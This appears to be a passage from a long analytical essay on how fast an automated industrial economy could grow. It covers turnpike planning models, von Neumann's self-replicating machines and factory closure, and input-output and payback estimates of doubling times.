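In the 10 per cent case, about 1.2 per cent of output was initially in the wrong industries compared with the turnpike. Under the best plan, this share was below 0.1 per cent after one year and still below 1 per cent after five. The economy then left the turnpike, and the share rose to 5 per cent in year 7, 38 per cent in year 9 and 92 per cent in year 10, when trade, supply and other services made up nine tenths of output and heavy industry had closed down. Nobody would carry out this ending, which appears because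 the model's objective excludes what happens after year 10. Planners can avoid it by solving for a longer period and discarding the last years.

The quick start is less impressive because the Soviet economy began so close to the turnpike. Kuboniwa also warns that the model omits construction lags of several years, which mattered greatly in Soviet planning. An economy that had to build new power stations and steelworks before it could change its mix would take longer to adjust.

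The best-known application of turnpike theory comes from Japan. In *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System*, Jinkichi Tsukui (1966) proved a strong turnpike theorem for a model that planners could fill with real data. Industries in the model need stocks of capital goods as well as materials, and each can choose among several production methods. Tsukui also proved that the planner's implicit prices, which measure how much an extra unit of each good would add to the final result, have their own turnpike, the von Neumann prices.

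*Japan's High-Growth Postwar Period* (Yoshioka and Kawasaki, 2016), a history of Japanese economic planning, describes Tsukui's 1968 test of the theory on Japan's economy between 1955 and 1960. Tsukui used linear programming to compute the most efficient growth path and found that the actual path differed from it very little. Tsukui concluded that from 1955 to 1959 Japan had grown with an efficiency that would have been hard to achieve even under intensive central planning.

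If Tsukui was right about the mix of industries, Japanese firms found it largely without guidance from the government's targets. Yoshioka and Kawasaki report that the 1955 plan assumed growth of 5 per cent a year, and the economy grew about twice as fast. The next plan assumed growth of 6.5 per cent a year, with private investment rising by 4 per cent, but the economy grew by 10.5 per cent and private investment by 17.4 per cent. Because the test uses a model filled with data on Japanese industry, it can show that Japan combined its existing methods well, but not how fast Japan might have grown with other methods.

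Tsukui later advised the Economic Planning Agency, which built what it called the Turnpike Model. The planners departed from the pure theory by limiting how fast exports and imports could rise, asking experts in each industry to forecast technical change, and assuming that capital installed in one industry could not move to another. They also maximised benefits from consumption and public amenities rather than final stocks. The best path was no longer a straight line of balanced growth, but changing the required final stocks still did not alter it. The government used the model for *Japan in the Year 2000*, a 1982 set of long-term projections.

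## Self-replicating machines and factories

Von Neumann's growth model starts from a list of production processes. Whether machines could carry out all of them is an engineering question, and von Neumann also did the first serious work on that question by designing a machine that copies itself.

### Building from a description

According to an old argument, no machine can copy itself because it would need a complete description of itself. That description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) list this among the usual objections in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study.

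Von Neumann avoided the regress by leaving the description out of the description. It covers only the machine, which has three parts:

- a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it specifies
- a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the machine replicates. The controller first has the copier make two copies of the description. The constructor then uses up one copy while building a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

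Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, gives the same logic in symbols. Let d(X) be the description of a machine X. The constructor A turns d(X) into X, the copier B turns d(X) into a second d(X), and the combined machine D does both:

D with d(X) → X with d(X)

This works for any X, so it works when X is D itself:

D with d(D) → D with d(D)

A self-replicating machine must both follow its description and copy it. A constructor with its own description but no copier can build another constructor, but the new one has no description and cannot build anything. If the parent keeps its description and continues building, the number of machines goes 1, 2, 3, 4, whereas with a copier it goes 1, 2, 4, 8.

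Copying the description also makes changes to it heritable. An error in the description passes to every later generation, but a dent in the parent's arm does not, because the constructor builds the new arm from the description. According to *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann set aside crystal growth as a trivial kind of self-reproduction and looked for machines that could inherit mutations and become more complex.

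A universal constructor can build any machine made from the available kinds of parts. In slides for a NASA talk, the space engineer Alex Ellery points out that universal construction is sufficient for self-replication but not necessary. A machine that can build only a few things can still copy itself if it is one of those things.

In the physical version of the design, von Neumann imagined a "practically unlimited supply of these parts floating around in a large container". The machine picks up a part, throws it back if it isn't the one its instructions specify, and joins the right ones together. He later moved the problem to a grid of cells, each in one of 29 states, where he could prove that the scheme works, but he did not explain in either version where the parts come from.

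### How finished are the parts?

If the parts are finished enough, replication becomes trivial. In Freitas and Gilbreath's example, a robot "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot of the same type that lacks only that part. At the opposite extreme, a machine could start from loose atoms, which not even living things do. In an email circulated as *FYI*, a member of the NASA team listed the possibilities in between: blocks of pure elements, rolled bars and wire, ready-made gears, and finished motors and chips.

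A device that makes exact copies of itself from any of these inputs is self-replicating in some sense. Economic growth depends on how much of the work of making a machine is done by the self-replicating system itself. If people and ordinary factories produce the robots' motors, the number of robots can grow only as fast as motor output.

A system's closure is the share of its needs that it supplies for itself. In a paper from the same NASA study, Freitas and Zachary (1981) separate closure of matter, energy and information. A factory that runs on its own solar panels but takes orders from operators elsewhere has energy closure, but not full information closure. For closure of matter, the system needs the right raw materials and the ability to turn them into every part, in large enough quantities and fast enough.

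Closure is hard because each machine added to make a missing part contains parts of its own. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of parts, and the machines that make them add 500 new kinds. If the machines for those add another 250, and so on, the list stops at 2,000. The list ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new part, which is Freitas and Zachary's condition for closure.

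They also calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process. For each element, the soil needed per tonne of machinery is

(share of the element in the machinery) ÷ (its share in the soil × the share that processing recovers)

If an element makes up 1 per cent of the machinery and 0.1 per cent of the soil, and processing recovers 93 per cent of it, each tonne of machinery takes almost 11 tonnes of soil. The total depends on the element that is scarcest relative to need, since the others come out of the same soil. It was 45 tonnes for a factory designed around 18 elements, and 2,984 tonnes for one with the mix of 84 elements that American industry used in the 1970s. In both cases, 2 to 14 tonnes of soil were enough for more than 90 per cent closure by mass, and almost all the additional soil was needed for the last few per cent.

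Designers therefore try to do without rare elements or import them. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes simple designs and common minerals for a machine on the Moon, but the machine would still need some asteroid material for full closure. Freitas and Zachary thought importing 5 to 10 per cent might be cheaper. They call such imports "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

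### The arithmetic of imports

A system that makes 95 per cent of its own mass (95 per cent closure) needs 50 kilograms of imports for every tonne of machinery it builds, so each imported tonne is enough for 20 tonnes of machinery. That figure is 10 tonnes at 90 per cent closure and 100 tonnes at 99 per cent.

This multiplication is useful, but it doesn't give exponential growth. If one tonne of imports arrives every year, a system with 95 per cent closure can build 20 tonnes of machinery a year, however large it already is. Wear slows growth further, because replacements also need imported parts. If a tenth of the machinery wears out each year, growth stops at 200 tonnes, when all 20 tonnes of new machinery go to replacements.

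Exponential growth requires imports to grow as fast as the system. For example, 1,000 tonnes of machinery growing at a continuous rate of 0.3 per year, with 10 per cent annual wear, builds 400 tonnes a year and imports 20. Ten years later it is 20 times as large and imports 400 tonnes a year.

The system could pay for these imports with exports, but it would grow more slowly. Suppose it has to export 20 tonnes of its own products to buy one tonne of parts. Each new tonne of machinery then requires 1.95 tonnes of the system's output, 0.95 tonnes for the machinery itself and one tonne for export. The system makes only 380 of the 400 tonnes itself, or 0.38 tonnes a year per tonne of machinery. The growth rate therefore falls from 0.3 to 0.38/1.95 − 0.1, or about 0.095, and the doubling time rises from 2.3 years to 7.3. If a tonne of imports required 57 tonnes of exports, the system could only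 replace what wears out.

Closure by mass can therefore be very misleading for chips, which can cost thousands of times as much per kilogram as steel. A system that imported only 0.1 per cent of its mass, at 10,000 times the price per kilogram of its exports, would have to export ten tonnes for every tonne it built. For the system to keep growing, buyers must also want more and more of its exports, and chip makers must be able to expand. If the supply of chips grows by 10 per cent a year and nothing can replace them, the whole system eventually grows at 10 per cent a year.

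### Designs on paper

Most detailed designs are for the Moon or for deserts, where workers are expensive and land is free.

| Design | Starting size | Closure | Replication time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA summer study, 1980 | 100 tonnes | Full closure is the goal; 90–95% with imports may be cheaper | 1 year |
| Lackner and Wendt, 1995 | A colony the size of a football field | Materials from ten common elements; not shown for the machines | 3 to 6 months |
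| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, with later deliveries bringing the total to 12–41 | Rises to 100% over six generations | About 2 years per generation |

The NASA factory is a disc 120 metres across under a roof of solar cells. Mobile robots dig up soil and melt it into paving. Chemical plants separate the elements, other machines cast and cut parts, and assembly robots put them together. The team estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes. A phone can now store that much, so copying the instructions, which von Neumann worried about, is the easy part of replication.

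Freitas and Zachary expected output to reach a million tonnes a year after ten years of growth. A factory that makes its own weight in a year, and puts each new machine to work at once, grows by a factor of about 2.7 each year rather than 2. This is a continuous growth rate of 1 per year, or a doubling time of eight months. The team chose the starting weight and the one-year replication time as trial values and then estimated what equipment such a factory would need, so the study gives no independent evidence that a real factory would replicate in a year.

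An earlier NASA working group had shown why replication was attractive. As *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recounts, a 100-tonne lunar plant that could not copy itself would take 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells. If the plant and its copies could each make one copy a year for 13 years, there would be 8,192 plants, and they would finish the job in the fourteenth year.

The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt proposed a self-replicating system on Earth. Its machines, called auxons, are 10 to 30 centimetres long and run on electrified tracks between solar panels. Some dig up desert soil, others carry it to ovens as hot as 2,300°C, and others shape the metals and assemble new panels and auxons. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, Freitas and Merkle (2004) credit the design with a complete cycle for separating ten common elements,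 in which every process chemical is itself made from those elements. But they note that Lackner and Wendt do not specify which elements the auxons, the furnaces or the chip plant would contain. The proposal therefore does not show that the machines could be built from those ten elements.

In the Discover magazine article *Robot, Build Thyself*, Bass reports that a colony starting from a football field and doubling every six months could cover the continent in ten years. This is far off, because the 20 doublings in ten years would cover only about 5,600 square kilometres. Covering North America would take 32 doublings, which is 16 years at six months each or 8 years at three months each. The estimated development cost was also imprecise, ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

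*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes starting space industry with a system that cannot copy itself. The first landing brings excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots, which people on Earth operate remotely. These build cruder machines, 2.5 times as heavy as the originals, out of poor alloys. Each later generation makes better materials and a larger share of its own electronics, from 90 per cent in the third generation to 95 in the fourth, 99 in the fifth and 100 in the sixth.

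By the end of the model, there are between 156 and 40,000 tonnes of equipment on the Moon, depending on how fast the machines work. If chips always had to come from Earth, the mass launched would grow exponentially along with the industry.

The timing depends heavily on the printers. A starting set makes 4 kilograms of parts an hour, so it would take 80 days to print its own weight without stopping, 115 days if it had sunlight 70 per cent of the time, and more than nine months if the copies were also 2.5 times as heavy. Commercial printers of the time were three to five times slower than the model assumes, and at the slower speeds a generation could take ten years. Metzger and colleagues suggest printing moulds and casting most parts instead. Small changes also compound over generations, so cutting sunlight from 70 to 40 per cent of the time reduces the final size of the industry more than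 tenfold. The researchers' cost estimates leave out developing the technology and paying the remote operators.

### What machines have done so far

RepRap, an open-source 3D printer, prints its own plastic parts. People supply the motors, electronics and metal parts and assemble the printer. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery (2016) treats making motors and electronics as the missing step, because a self-replicating factory has to make every component and the tools that make them.

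Modular robots can assemble copies of themselves, but they don't make the parts. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) demonstrated this with identical modules, each containing motors, a battery, a small computer and magnets. A robot made of five modules collected five loose ones, which folded into a second robot and broke away. A three-module robot did the same. People built all the modules, and an operator steered the parent robot to each loose module and judged by eye whether it had docked. Each type of robot succeeded once, and nobody has yet tested whether the offspring can make a third generation.

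This is close to the robot with the missing fuse, although moving, docking and separating are real mechanical problems. Assembly from prepared parts can also be fast. Freitas and Merkle describe a LEGO robot that copied itself far faster than expected for its weight, because it was simple and had few steps to perform. We can infer little from its speed about how fast a machine that has to start with ore could copy itself.

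Several companies now advertise factories where robots make robots. In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened one in Liuzhou that can produce 10,000 humanoid robots a year. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), UBTECH's own robots unstack, load and carry materials there, alongside human staff. Kanchwala (2026), in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, adds that they help with testing. At one robot every ten minutes, the line would take about 1,700 hours to make 10,000, less than a fifth of a year. Demand is well below capacity, with UBTECH selling 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026.

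At Agile Robots' factory in Munich, robots do more of the assembly. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* that people still handle the hands and final assembly.

Freitas and Zachary describe a plant that the Japanese company FANUC planned to open in late 1980, where robots would build other robots. It was to have 100 supervisors and produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in its first year. FANUC hoped to reach $300 million within five years with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. Such a factory can save much labour without coming close to closure, because its bearings, chips, magnets and steel come from outside, as do the machines that make them.

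### The unit that replicates

A single self-copying robot would need a miniature version of every industry it depends on, and many industrial processes do not shrink well. In the NASA design, the smallest practical acid plant for separating elements weighed about a tonne, and many other subsystems were also near their minimum size. A plant for advanced chips is far larger, so a replicating unit that includes one must also be large, however small its robots are.

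Sharing production between sites solves most of this problem. Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" for their lunar industry because no group of machines in it copies itself as a unit. One laboratory can make chips for the whole Moon, while other sites make metals or robots and transport links them. Businesses and living species also depend on many others. The sites don't have to copy themselves at the same time either. The network grows as long as some site in it makes each kind of machine, which is the condition in von Neumann's growth model.

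*It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, a post on LessWrong, proposes a small unit called an "autofac", a robot-run machine shop that weighs 50 kilograms and fills one cubic metre. It is an ordinary 6,250-kilogram shop scaled down to one-fifth its size in each dimension, and it would import the parts it could not make. Participants in the discussion say that machine shops still need people for jobs such as changing cutting tips and clearing tangles of metal shavings. Better robots could take over those jobs, but the shop would still depend on outside industry for parts.

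A large industrial network also has a financial advantage, because it sells trucks, power and tools while it expands and can change its designs along the way. Freitas and Merkle doubt that anyone would invest in a large self-copying machine. They estimate that the 20 doublings needed for a millionfold expansion would take ordinary machinery 2 to 20 years. Investors would have to pay skilled operators all that time for a factory that might be obsolete by the end. Their objection is strong against a seed that sells nothing until it is fully grown.

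The world economy also already has most of the closure that a new seed would have to achieve. Freitas and Zachary note that its machines already make all its other machines, with people doing part of the work. To close the loop, robots and AI would have to take over that work, but no one would have to build a new miniature version of every industry. When they wrote, no one knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and the present world economy gives only an upper limit.

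## What a closed industrial loop must produce

The designers of a self-replicating factory have to work out its parts list from scratch, but government statisticians have already done much of that work for the existing economy. Their input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry. Combined with data on machines and buildings, these tables can show which industries a closed loop needs and in what proportions.

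The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. His Nobel lecture, *Structure of the World Economy* (1973), describes an economy as a system of processes that use one another's outputs. Chemical plants, for example, use coal directly as a raw material and indirectly through the electricity they buy from coal-burning power stations.

### Direct and indirect inputs

Imagine an economy with two industries, each producing $100 billion worth of goods a year:

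| Sold by | To steelmakers | To machinery makers | Left over | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel industry | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Machinery industry | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |

The machinery that the two industries buy here is used up within the year, like drill bits and bearings. Dividing each industry's purchases by its output gives the inputs it needs per dollar of output. Making a dollar of steel takes 20 cents of steel and 20 cents of machinery, while making a dollar of machinery takes 30 cents of each. These four numbers form the coefficient matrix, A. (In the one-good formula, A stood for what a machine can make in a year.) If x lists the industries' outputs, Ax lists the inputs they use up.

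Suppose customers order one more dollar of machinery. Making it takes 30 cents of steel and 30 cents of machinery. Making those inputs takes another 15 cents of each, then 7.5 cents of each, and so on. The total comes to $0.60 of steel and $1.60 of machinery, including the dollar that the customers receive. Half of the steel is an indirect requirement, which the machinery makers' own purchases do not show. For any order c, the total output needed is

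x = c + Ac + A²c + … = (I − A)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged.

The total is finite only if the industries produce more than they use up. A dollar of steel uses up 20 cents of steel directly and about 9 cents more through the machinery it needs, or 29 cents in all. If it used up more than a dollar, the two industries could not even maintain themselves. In 1949 David Hawkins and Herbert Simon published a general test, now called the Hawkins–Simon condition. Take the top-left entry of I − A, then the top-left block of two rows and two columns, and so on up to the whole matrix. The determinant of each must be positive. For two industries, this means

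1 − a₁₁ > 0 and (1 − a₁₁)(1 − a₂₂) − a₁₂a₂₁ > 0

In the example, the two values are 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.5. Both are positive, so the economy yields a surplus. A table in dollars always passes this test if every industry sells its output for more than it spends on inputs.

Mathematicians knew these matrices as Frobenius matrices before economists used them, as Dorfman (1973) points out in *Wassily Leontief's contribution to economics*. He also recalls that Leontief was delighted to discover that Robert Remak had proposed a theoretical version seven years before Leontief did. Remak's work may have prompted von Neumann's model.

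### Adding capital and wear

A table of yearly purchases leaves out the machines and buildings already in place, which is why the growth rates calculated in the 1960s were so implausible. Two more matrices account for this capital. The capital matrix, K, lists how many dollars' worth of each capital good an industry needs per dollar of yearly output. The depreciation matrix, D, lists how many dollars' worth of each capital good the industry wears out in a year per dollar of yearly output.

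Output then has four uses: materials, replacements, new capital and consumption.

x = Ax + Dx + K(dx/dt) + c

New capital depends on how fast output is rising, since each extra dollar of yearly output requires the capital listed in K. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then dx/dt = gx. Setting consumption to zero and rearranging gives the equation for balanced growth:

(I − A − D)x = gKx

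On the left is what remains after materials and replacements. On the right is the new capital that growth at rate g requires.

Suppose steelmakers need $2 of machines per dollar of yearly output, machinery makers need $0.50, and a tenth of the machines wear out each year. If each industry produces $100 billion a year, the economy has $250 billion of machines. Of the $50 billion of new machinery it has to spare each year, $25 billion replaces worn-out machines and the other $25 billion is enough for 10 per cent growth. Another $50 billion of steel has no use in the loop.

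If the economy instead made $30 billion of steel and $80 billion of machinery, the two industries would use all the steel as material and have $50 billion of machinery left over. With only $100 billion of machines to maintain, replacements would take $10 billion of that. The remaining $40 billion would let the economy grow at 0.40 per year, four times as fast as before, with the same production methods.

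These proportions, 3 to 8, are an eigenvector. Multiplying a list by a matrix usually changes its proportions, but an eigenvector keeps them and only changes in size, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The growth equation takes this form when rewritten as

(I − A − D)⁻¹Kx = (1/g)x

The matrix on the left gives all the output needed, directly and indirectly, to build the capital for a given mix of production. Its largest eigenvalue is 2.5 years, the time the economy would need to build a second set of machines if its output stayed constant. The von Neumann growth rate is the inverse, 0.40 per year, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the mix of production that grows fastest. According to the Perron–Frobenius theorem, when all industries depend on one another, this is the only eigenvector with all positive entries, so any other solution would require negative output from some industry.

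At von Neumann prices, which give every industry the same return, steel would cost 50 per cent more relative to machinery than it does now, because steelmaking uses four times as much capital per dollar of output as machinery production.

With a single industry, the matrices become ordinary numbers and the equation reduces to

g = (1 − A − D)/K

If producing a dollar of output per year requires 90 cents of capital and uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacements, 45 cents is left to reinvest, and the growth rate is g = 0.45/0.90 = 0.50 per year.

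### Filling in the matrices

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this equation to 398 US industries. The coefficient matrix comes from dividing each industry's purchases by its output, using the tables for 2017. These are the most recent because the underlying survey takes place every five years and, as Binder explains, the tables take years to build.

The capital matrix takes more work because official statistics give the value of equipment and structures for only about 70 broad industries. Each of the 398 industries is therefore assigned its group's capital requirement. Other statistics divide the capital into roughly 60 types, such as metalworking machinery, trucks and warehouses, and Binder matches each type to the industry that makes it. Where these details are missing, the calculation uses the economy-wide average investment mix. Structures make up about half of the total capital.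 The depreciation matrix uses the same types of capital, with separate rates for equipment and structures.

Private accounts omit roads and public water systems, so the loop would use them for free without a correction. Binder adds $4.9 trillion of highways and streets, divided among industries according to how much transport they buy. Binder also divides $1.5 trillion of water and sewage systems according to each industry's spending on utilities, and assigns $0.7 trillion of public power plant to the electricity industry.

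The last adjustment is for utilization. A factory that runs more hours makes more from the same machines, so it needs less capital per dollar of output, but a tonne of steel still takes as much ore. Binder therefore scales down the capital requirement and leaves the materials unchanged. Wear per dollar of output also falls, assuming machines wear out with age rather than use. In the one-industry example, running every plant 1.5 times as long lowers capital to 60 cents and replacements to 3.3 cents per dollar of output, which raises growth from 0.50 to 0.78. If machines wore out in proportion to use, growth would be 0.75.

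The data on factories' spare capacity and weekly hours come from a Census Bureau survey. Binder has to use other sources for mines, which typically operate 46 hours a week, utilities, which operate 140, and construction, which operates 40. Power plants therefore have much less room to increase their hours than building sites do.

### Robots and computing as industries

So far the calculation treats labour as free. To include the cost of the robots and computing that replace it, Binder adds an industry for each, bringing the total to 400 industries. Other industries buy robot bodies and keep them as capital. They also buy computing as a service from data centres, which own the servers and run the AI that controls the robots and does the office work.

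In the central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and works almost around the clock, so it replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each. That is roughly 10 cents of robots per dollar of yearly physical labour ($30,000 / $280,000). The estimate assumes that robots work as fast as people and cost less than present humanoids, most of which Binder prices in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

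For computing, Binder uses a 2020 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that a quadrillion (10¹⁵) calculations per second would plausibly match the human brain. People work only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a computer running continuously needs 0.23 quadrillion calculations per second to replace one worker. A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 quadrillion, enough to replace 130 workers. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs $425,000, or about 5 cents per dollar of yearly labour.

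Replacing any worker requires computing, and replacing a physical worker also requires a robot body. In each industry, Binder counts as physical the employees classed in labour statistics as production or nonsupervisory staff. This probably overstates the need for bodies, since in service industries many of these employees work at desks. Later, *The AI Industrial Explosion* divides the work of the loop into tasks and finds that only 33 per cent require movement and manual dexterity. Another 8 per cent involve inspecting and measuring, and 6 per cent involve operating machines such as cranes. More than half would be unnecessary without people or could be done remotely.

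The new industries also need recipes, but no official table covers mass-produced robots. Binder therefore blends the inputs of existing industries: 40 per cent machinery, 30 per cent electronics, 20 per cent motor vehicles and 10 per cent electrical equipment. The robot factory needs as much capital as a car factory. Data centres have the same running costs as today's data-processing companies, except that electricity rises from 0.8 to 3.8 per cent of revenue. About half of their capital is semiconductors.

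In the one-industry example, suppose wages are 30 per cent of the value of output. Replacing the workers takes 0.30 × (0.10 + 0.05) = 0.045 dollars of extra capital per dollar of output, so growth falls to 0.45/0.945 = 0.48. The effect is small because robots and servers cost little compared with the rest of the plant.

This simplification assumes one robot body for every worker, which is too many, but it leaves out wear on the robots and servers, their electricity and the data centres' other running costs. If a fifth of the robots and servers wear out each year, growth falls to 0.47. A single-industry model also doesn't show which other industries have to expand to supply the robots.

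The result depends heavily on computing needs, the least certain of these assumptions. Carlsmith's plausible range for them spans four orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* also calls them highly uncertain, and warns that demand could raise the price of computing hardware, although better technology would probably lower it. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, growth in the example would fall to 0.19, or to 0.06 with wear included. Nobody would automate at that point, because replacing worn-out servers would cost as much each year as the wages saved. Binder's results, in which labour costs have little effect, therefore assume that AI is already much cheaper than people.

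### What stays in the loop

*The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the present US economy with the maximum-growth composition:

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% | 4 times |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% | 16 times |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% | 11 times |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% | 6 times |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% | 6 times |
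| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% | 3 times |
| Robots | – | 1.4% | – |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% | – |

The first six industries grow from about a tenth of output to more than three fifths. Robots and data centres together make up about 2 per cent, so most of an automated economy's output would be buildings, machines and metal. Binder puts mining at about 1 per cent of output. The shares are calculated at today's prices, which would change as the economy changed, as the price of steel does in the two-industry example.

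A closed industrial loop does not need consumer goods, because no industry uses them to make anything else. For the same reason, it does not need most services, including the work of waiters, doctors, teachers and childminders. Research is also unnecessary if production methods stay the same, although someone must already have designed the robots. An economy that produced only what the loop needs would make almost nothing for people to consume.

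Some services remain in the loop because firms buy them as inputs. If a mining company pays for its workers' lunches, the table counts those meals as a cost of producing ore. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* notes that the basic calculation also includes office rent, payroll systems and vehicle cabs, even after robots have replaced the people who used them. The calculation therefore somewhat overstates what an automated loop would have to produce.

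### What the tables can hide

The growth rate is the same whether goods are measured in dollars or in physical units, as long as all buyers pay the same price for a given good. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry example, a dollar of machinery would contain 60 cents of steel instead of 30, but a dollar of steel would take half as much machinery to make, so the growth rate would still be 0.40. Dollar figures can distort the growth rate when one industry sells cheap steel bars to builders and expensive alloys to aircraft makers, because a dollar then buys builders more metal than it buys aircraft makers.

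Reported profits can also distort the figures. In Binder's comparison of 18 rich countries, Ireland's growth rate is about twice the average because multinational companies report profits there that Irish factories did not earn. This makes Irish capital look far more productive than it is.

Errors from averaging are harder to correct. The calculation uses the average capital requirement of each broad group for every detailed industry in it, so a chip factory appears to need no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics maker. The 2017 tables also combine iron mining with precious-metal mining, and eight industries, including the postal service, have no capital.

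Binder argues that averaging industries together lowers the growth rate, since a US calculation with 45 industries gives a rate 11 per cent lower than the one with 398. The comparison is inconclusive because the two calculations also use different capital data. Averaging could instead raise the rate by hiding an industry that is slow to expand. The capital matrix also omits inventories, since it covers only equipment and structures. If the one-industry economy had to hold a month's output in stock, its growth rate would fall from 0.50 to about 0.46.

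*Hawkins–Simon Conditions* (Nikaido, 2018) lists the standard assumptions that each industry makes a single good, uses its inputs in fixed proportions and has constant returns to scale. Real industries often break the first assumption. For example, an oil refinery makes petrol and diesel together, which von Neumann's model can represent but Leontief's cannot.

Assuming fixed proportions works well over short periods. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and, according to Binder, came within a couple of percentage points. But machinery's share of output didn't rise anywhere near sixteenfold over those years. Firms would probably respond to cheap robot labour by choosing methods that use less capital, so on this point the calculation is more likely to understate growth than overstate it.

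American factories use many foreign parts, which the table counts together with domestic ones. Binder assumes a closed economy that makes all these parts itself by American methods. That assumption is reasonable for estimating how fast modern industry as a whole could expand, but it doesn't show that the United States has the plants to do it alone.

Industry-level data can also hide a single critical machine. Almost all the machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML. The table groups these few purchases with much simpler equipment from the same industry, and the calculation assumes that the whole industry can grow at the same rate. If ASML's output grew more slowly and nothing could replace its machines, production of advanced chips would fall behind the rest of the loop. How much this would matter is disputed, partly because many products can use older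 chips.

The table omits scarce know-how. The calculation converts wages into robots and computing at the same rate whether a worker sweeps floors or is one of the few people who can get a new chip factory to work. Binder replies later in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that an AI able to do all remote work would need to be good at acquiring tacit knowledge anyway, and could then copy it to every robot. That may well be true once one AI has learned the skill, but it would first have to learn from the engineers who have it or rediscover it by trial and error, and the growth equation includes no time for either.

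## Doubling times with today's production methods

The same official data that show what a closed loop must produce also show how fast it could grow. One cruder method divides the value of factories by what they add to output in a year, and another calculates how soon a robot earns back its price. All three methods assume full automation but no other change in technology.

### Capital divided by value added

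A factory with $1 billion of plant that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for a second factory after one year. Value added is a firm's sales minus the materials and services it buys. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, apply this reasoning to American manufacturing, which in 2022 added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of capital:

5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

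(Their text has billions instead of trillions, and their summary table prints the fraction upside down.)

This is how long it would take to build a second set of factories if none started work until all were finished. If each new factory starts work at once, growth compounds at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 per year and capital doubles in 1.4 years. Wear slows this growth. Suppose half the capital is equipment that loses 15 per cent of its value a year, and half is structures that lose 3 per cent. Replacing worn capital then takes output equal to 9 per cent of the stock each year, which cuts growth to 0.39 per year and raises the doubling time to 1.8 years. The corrections for compounding and wear nearly cancel, so two years is a fair summary of these data.

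Value added includes wages, so the calculation treats labour as free. Davidson and Hadshar put labour at very roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect robots to cost less than that, and think running factories day and night would more than offset their cost. They then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less, because they expect AI to manage production better. This last step is a judgement based on how far the best workers and firms outperform the average. They estimate that AI could double the output of individual workers and triple that of firms, but consider a sixfold gain in speed too aggressive.

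Manufacturing is also not a closed loop. It buys ore, electricity and transport from other industries, which would have to double too. To use invented numbers, if these suppliers add $1 trillion of value a year with $4 trillion of capital, the combined ratio of capital to value added is 9.4/3.6, or 2.6 years. Suppliers that need little capital would lower the ratio instead, and an input-output table is needed to determine which effect is larger.

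### How soon a robot earns its price

A robot that could do a manual labourer's job would earn back its price much sooner. Davidson and Hadshar start from a labourer's pay of about $40,000 a year. They assume that the robot works day and night, which triples its output, and that AI directs it as well as the best workers, which doubles that output. The robot would then earn $240,000 a year and, at a price of $100,000, pay for itself in five months.

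*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates a doubling time of six weeks. A robot working all 8,760 hours of the year at $30 an hour earns about $260,000, close to the annual earnings in the other estimate, but Binder assumes that mass production cuts the robot's price to $30,000. That lower price accounts for almost all of the difference between six weeks and five months. AI servers pay back even sooner. The series gives a figure of about a week, although $425,000 for a server that replaces 130 workers, each paid $70,000 a year, works out to two and a half weeks.

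Davidson and Hadshar do not accept five months as a doubling time, partly because the robot's price covers only the rent of factory space. If owners normally recover a factory's cost over ten years, but the number of factories has to double every year, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Suppose factory costs make up $20,000 of the $100,000 price. If the robot has T years to pay for itself, it costs $80,000 + $20,000 × 10/T and earns $240,000 × T. Cost and earnings are equal when T is 1.1 years, so even a modest factory cost makes the payback time more than twice as long.

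Growing this fast would also be expensive, because a new factory now takes one to two years to build, and doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think that both problems become minor at a doubling time of about two years, so they lengthen their estimate to one to two years. They then shorten it to a year or less, because human cognitive labour may account for half the cost of a robot and AI would replace it. They give this method less weight than the first. Their overall estimate of the initial doubling time is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "on the order of a few years" in the appendix.

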